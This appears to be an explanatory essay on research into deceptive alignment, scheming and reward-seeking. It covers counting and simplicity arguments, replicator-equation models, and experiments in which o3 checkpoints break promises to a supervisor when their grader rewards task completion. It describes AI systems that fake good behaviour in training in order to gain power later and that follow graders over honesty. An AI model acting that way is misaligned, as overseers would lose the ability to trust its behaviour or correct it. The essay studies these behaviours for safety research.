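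"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a system that does well in training because it knows it is in training, and calls this deceptive alignment. In the paper's example, a robot plays five rounds on a small grid. The objective rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B. The first two rounds are training, and if the robot goes to B during them, the optimiser changes its goal to A. A robot that goes straight to B reaches B only once, while one that goes to A in both training rounds keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. This strategy requires a goal that extends beyond the next training update, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that training will end.

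Such a robot may have a shorter description than one with the intended goal, because it can work out from its surroundings what training rewards instead of storing all of it. But it has to use computation to work this out and to watch for the end of training.

| Preference | Searching for actions | Stand-in goals, if the system searches | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | favours | favours | favours |
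| Little computation | disfavours | favours | disfavours |

Gradient descent doesn't directly penalize complexity or extra reasoning. Neural networks tend towards simple functions, but a standard network performs the same number of calculations on every input, so extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it displaces useful work. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative and say it is unclear how much extra complexity and computation would be needed. On a hard task, the extra amount could be small compared with what the task itself requires.

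### Do most goals lead to scheming?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines these arguments in detail, using "scheming" to mean doing well in training as a way to gain power later. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so systems with goals as different as making paperclips and proving theorems could both have reason to scheme. Doing well in training without scheming requires a much more specific goal.

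The strict counting argument is that training will almost certainly produce a schemer, because all goals that do well in training are equally likely and nearly all of them are scheming goals. Carlsmith doesn't accept that they are equally likely. By analogy, a diner who prefers Mexican food may still eat Mexican in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith also points out that training selects strongly. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, an optimiser that halved the possibilities at each step could overcome those odds in 100 steps, and a large training run may have a million.

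He is persuaded by a weaker argument, which he calls "hazy". There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

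Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a scheming system could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. But a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it, so it still needs those parameters and can save only on the link between a concept and the model's decisions. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to single out any of them, so the saving could be as little as 50 parameters.

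Scheming also takes extra reasoning. If a model performs 10,000 sequential steps of computation and uses ten of them to decide to do well in training, that is 0.1% of its steps. The million parameters are a thousand times smaller as a share of all its parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit to a schemer of having a simple goal.

This comparison is rough because a share of the parameters and a share of the computation have different units. Losing 0.1% of the computation might matter less than losing a few important parameters. Carlsmith notes that a model might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work or store the conclusion. Both differences are so small that other choices, such as when to stop training, could outweigh them.

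The simplicity argument also implies, oddly, that if training strongly favoured the simplest possible goal, it should often produce goals unrelated to the training tasks. Carlsmith's example is a system that trained on collecting gold coins and ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. He doubts that this would happen, partly because the argument leaves out the path that training takes. A goal also has to be easy to reach from where the model starts, and concepts that matter during training are more likely to be within reach.

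### What does a count leave out?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything useful. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. As with the seven-bit strings, almost every rule that fits the training examples fails on new ones, so a rule picked at random would almost certainly have failed.

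Ordinary training avoids many bad solutions that the network could represent, including some close to the one it finds. Belrose and Pope describe work in which researchers deliberately trained classifiers to get the training examples right and other examples wrong. These classifiers did little better than guessing on new examples, yet their parameters were often close to those of a network that reached 98.5% accuracy through ordinary training.

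Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. Whether that is true depends on which possibilities one counts. A die lands on each face equally often, but not in every orientation equally often, since it almost never comes to rest on a corner.

One reply is to count parameter settings instead of functions. The experiments with random networks found that simple functions fill more of the parameter space, so this count predicts that networks will often generalise. A comment under Belrose and Pope's essay therefore describes counting and simplicity as two sides of the same argument.

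The result then depends on the weights. Suppose there are 1,000 stand-in goals for one intended goal, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight. If all the descriptions are equally long, the stand-ins together have 1,000 times the weight of the intended goal. If each stand-in takes ten more bits to describe than the intended goal, their combined weight is about the same as the intended goal's. If each takes twenty more, their combined weight is about a thousandth of the intended goal's.

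Belrose and Pope's example therefore refutes the unweighted count but not the weighted one. For goals, however, we don't know the weights, and even the right measure of simplicity is disputed. Belrose doubts that the simplicity bias of real networks has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a general form of counting arguments that applies "absent any strong reason" to expect the less numerous outcome. A known training bias would be such a reason if it applied to goals.

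Generalisation is also weaker evidence against scheming than against memorising. A schemer, unlike a network that has only memorised its data, would solve new problems correctly while it expected training to continue, so good results on new examples can't rule out scheming.

Good generalisation is more reassuring about stand-in goals that show up in behaviour. The discussion under the essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a game-playing agent was supposed to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough for the agent to learn the intended behaviour, even though many strange goals would still have fitted the new data.

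Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained system has a goal apart from its behaviour. They discuss a frog that snaps at flies. Nearly every small black dot the frog sees is a fly, so we can't tell from its ordinary behaviour whether it aims at flies or at dots. On their view, there is no hidden fact to discover, because a goal is a summary of how something behaves. But a frog that snaps at flies in its pond may also snap at pellets in a laboratory. Similarly, a trained system may behave badly in new situations even if it has no hidden goal, and on their view that behaviour is the thing to study.

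They put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to carry out. This argument applies best to reasoning that must fit in a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every word or part of a word, so it can carry out much longer chains.

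### Does reward become the goal?

One possible stand-in goal is reward itself. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, then does that. Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning need not produce such a model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept his point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. At the extreme, it could memorise a good action for every training situation.

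Turner's objection fits reinforcement learning, where a solution is harder to learn the more rarely the system tries it. If a system never reasons about its grader, training can't strengthen that reasoning, however much reward it would have earned. But if the reasoning does occur and helps earn reward, training can strengthen it like any other behaviour.

The behavioural selection model (2025) makes this more precise. As *Physics of RL* (2026) summarises it, patterns of reasoning that correlate with high reward become more common during training, which applies the idea behind the replicator equation to reasoning instead of actions. *Physics of RL* also models mathematically when reasoning about reward would beat habits that suit one task. This depends on how common such reasoning is at the start, how much more reward it earns, how quickly each approach improves, and how much of what a system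 learns in one training environment carries over to others.

In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win out over the habits if it starts out more successful and they improve slowly, or if both start out equally successful and the reasoning improves much faster. If the habits improve quickly, they can catch up before the reasoning spreads.

A simplified model shows why variety in environments could matter. Suppose reasoning about the grader initially earns 0.2 more reward than the habits, and this gap shrinks by about 10% per unit of time as the habits improve. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of reasoning about the grader grow at a rate equal to the gap. Their total growth in one environment is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7. If a tenth of this growth carries over to every other environment, while the habits don't carry over at all, the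 total growth with N environments is 2 × (1 + (N − 1)/10).

| Training environments | Final share, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Final share, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 0.004% |
| 26 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 61 | 99.9% | 55% |

In the *Physics of RL* simulations, more varied environments similarly favoured reasoning about reward, provided that this reasoning helped on average and carried over at least as well as the habits did. Van der Weij and colleagues also predicted in December 2026 that more varied training would favour strategies that work everywhere.

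These predictions depend on the model's assumptions. If habits carry over too, they close the gap sooner. *Physics of RL* also assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a system that reasons about reward, an assumption it calls probably unrealistic. Reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works everywhere. A comment under the post gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with graders. The model also leaves out penalties for long reasoning, which would discourage explicit thought about the grader.

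Similar equations have had some success predicting the results of real training runs. Reflection AI predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common they were beforehand and how much reward they earned compared with the alternatives. It fitted one constant to a single run and compared the predictions with the results of 318 runs. But these were behaviours a grader could recognise. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour earn the same reward, so the equation can't be used to tell which one a model has. Geodesic calls this the underspecification of model cognition.

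### Does a model side with its grader?

To find out whether a model follows its grader, researchers have to make the grader's preferences differ from everyone else's. Stating the difference in a prompt doesn't work well, because models may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues report one case in which a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned by training two copies of it on made-up documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For the other, the documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy would keep the promise more often if the model followed OpenAI's leadership, and the second would if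 it followed the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training. The table shows the share of attempts in which the checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
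|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader far more closely. Before seeing any of the documents, it already broke the promise about as often as the copy in the 87% condition. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much less common, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

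Later checkpoints might simply absorb documents better, whoever the documents are about. Højmark and colleagues checked for this with 14 coding tests, in which the documents described harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or developers, later checkpoints generally followed the grader's more often, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the conflict was between other parties, the models' choices changed little over training. This is good evidence that the training run specifically increased the grader's influence, at least on coding style.

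Learning to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, with a version of it trained to exploit faulty scoring. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. This fits the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which learning to cheat led to wider misbehaviour.

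None of this measures how often released models seek reward. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and released models usually go through more training, which could reduce the tendency or hide it. If a model does whatever it expects a grader to reward, safety training may only teach it what graders reward in the situations it covers, and the model would then do well on safety tests too. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might follow its grader on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

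In August 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a reward-seeking model. Researchers can use models like this to study how reward-seeking affects behaviour in other settings, but not to estimate how often ordinary training would produce the tendency, because the designers put it there.

Following the grader also doesn't mean that a model is scheming. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, as in deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues' test counts both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. Models with different motivations could respond to the documents in the same way but behave differently when nobody is grading them.
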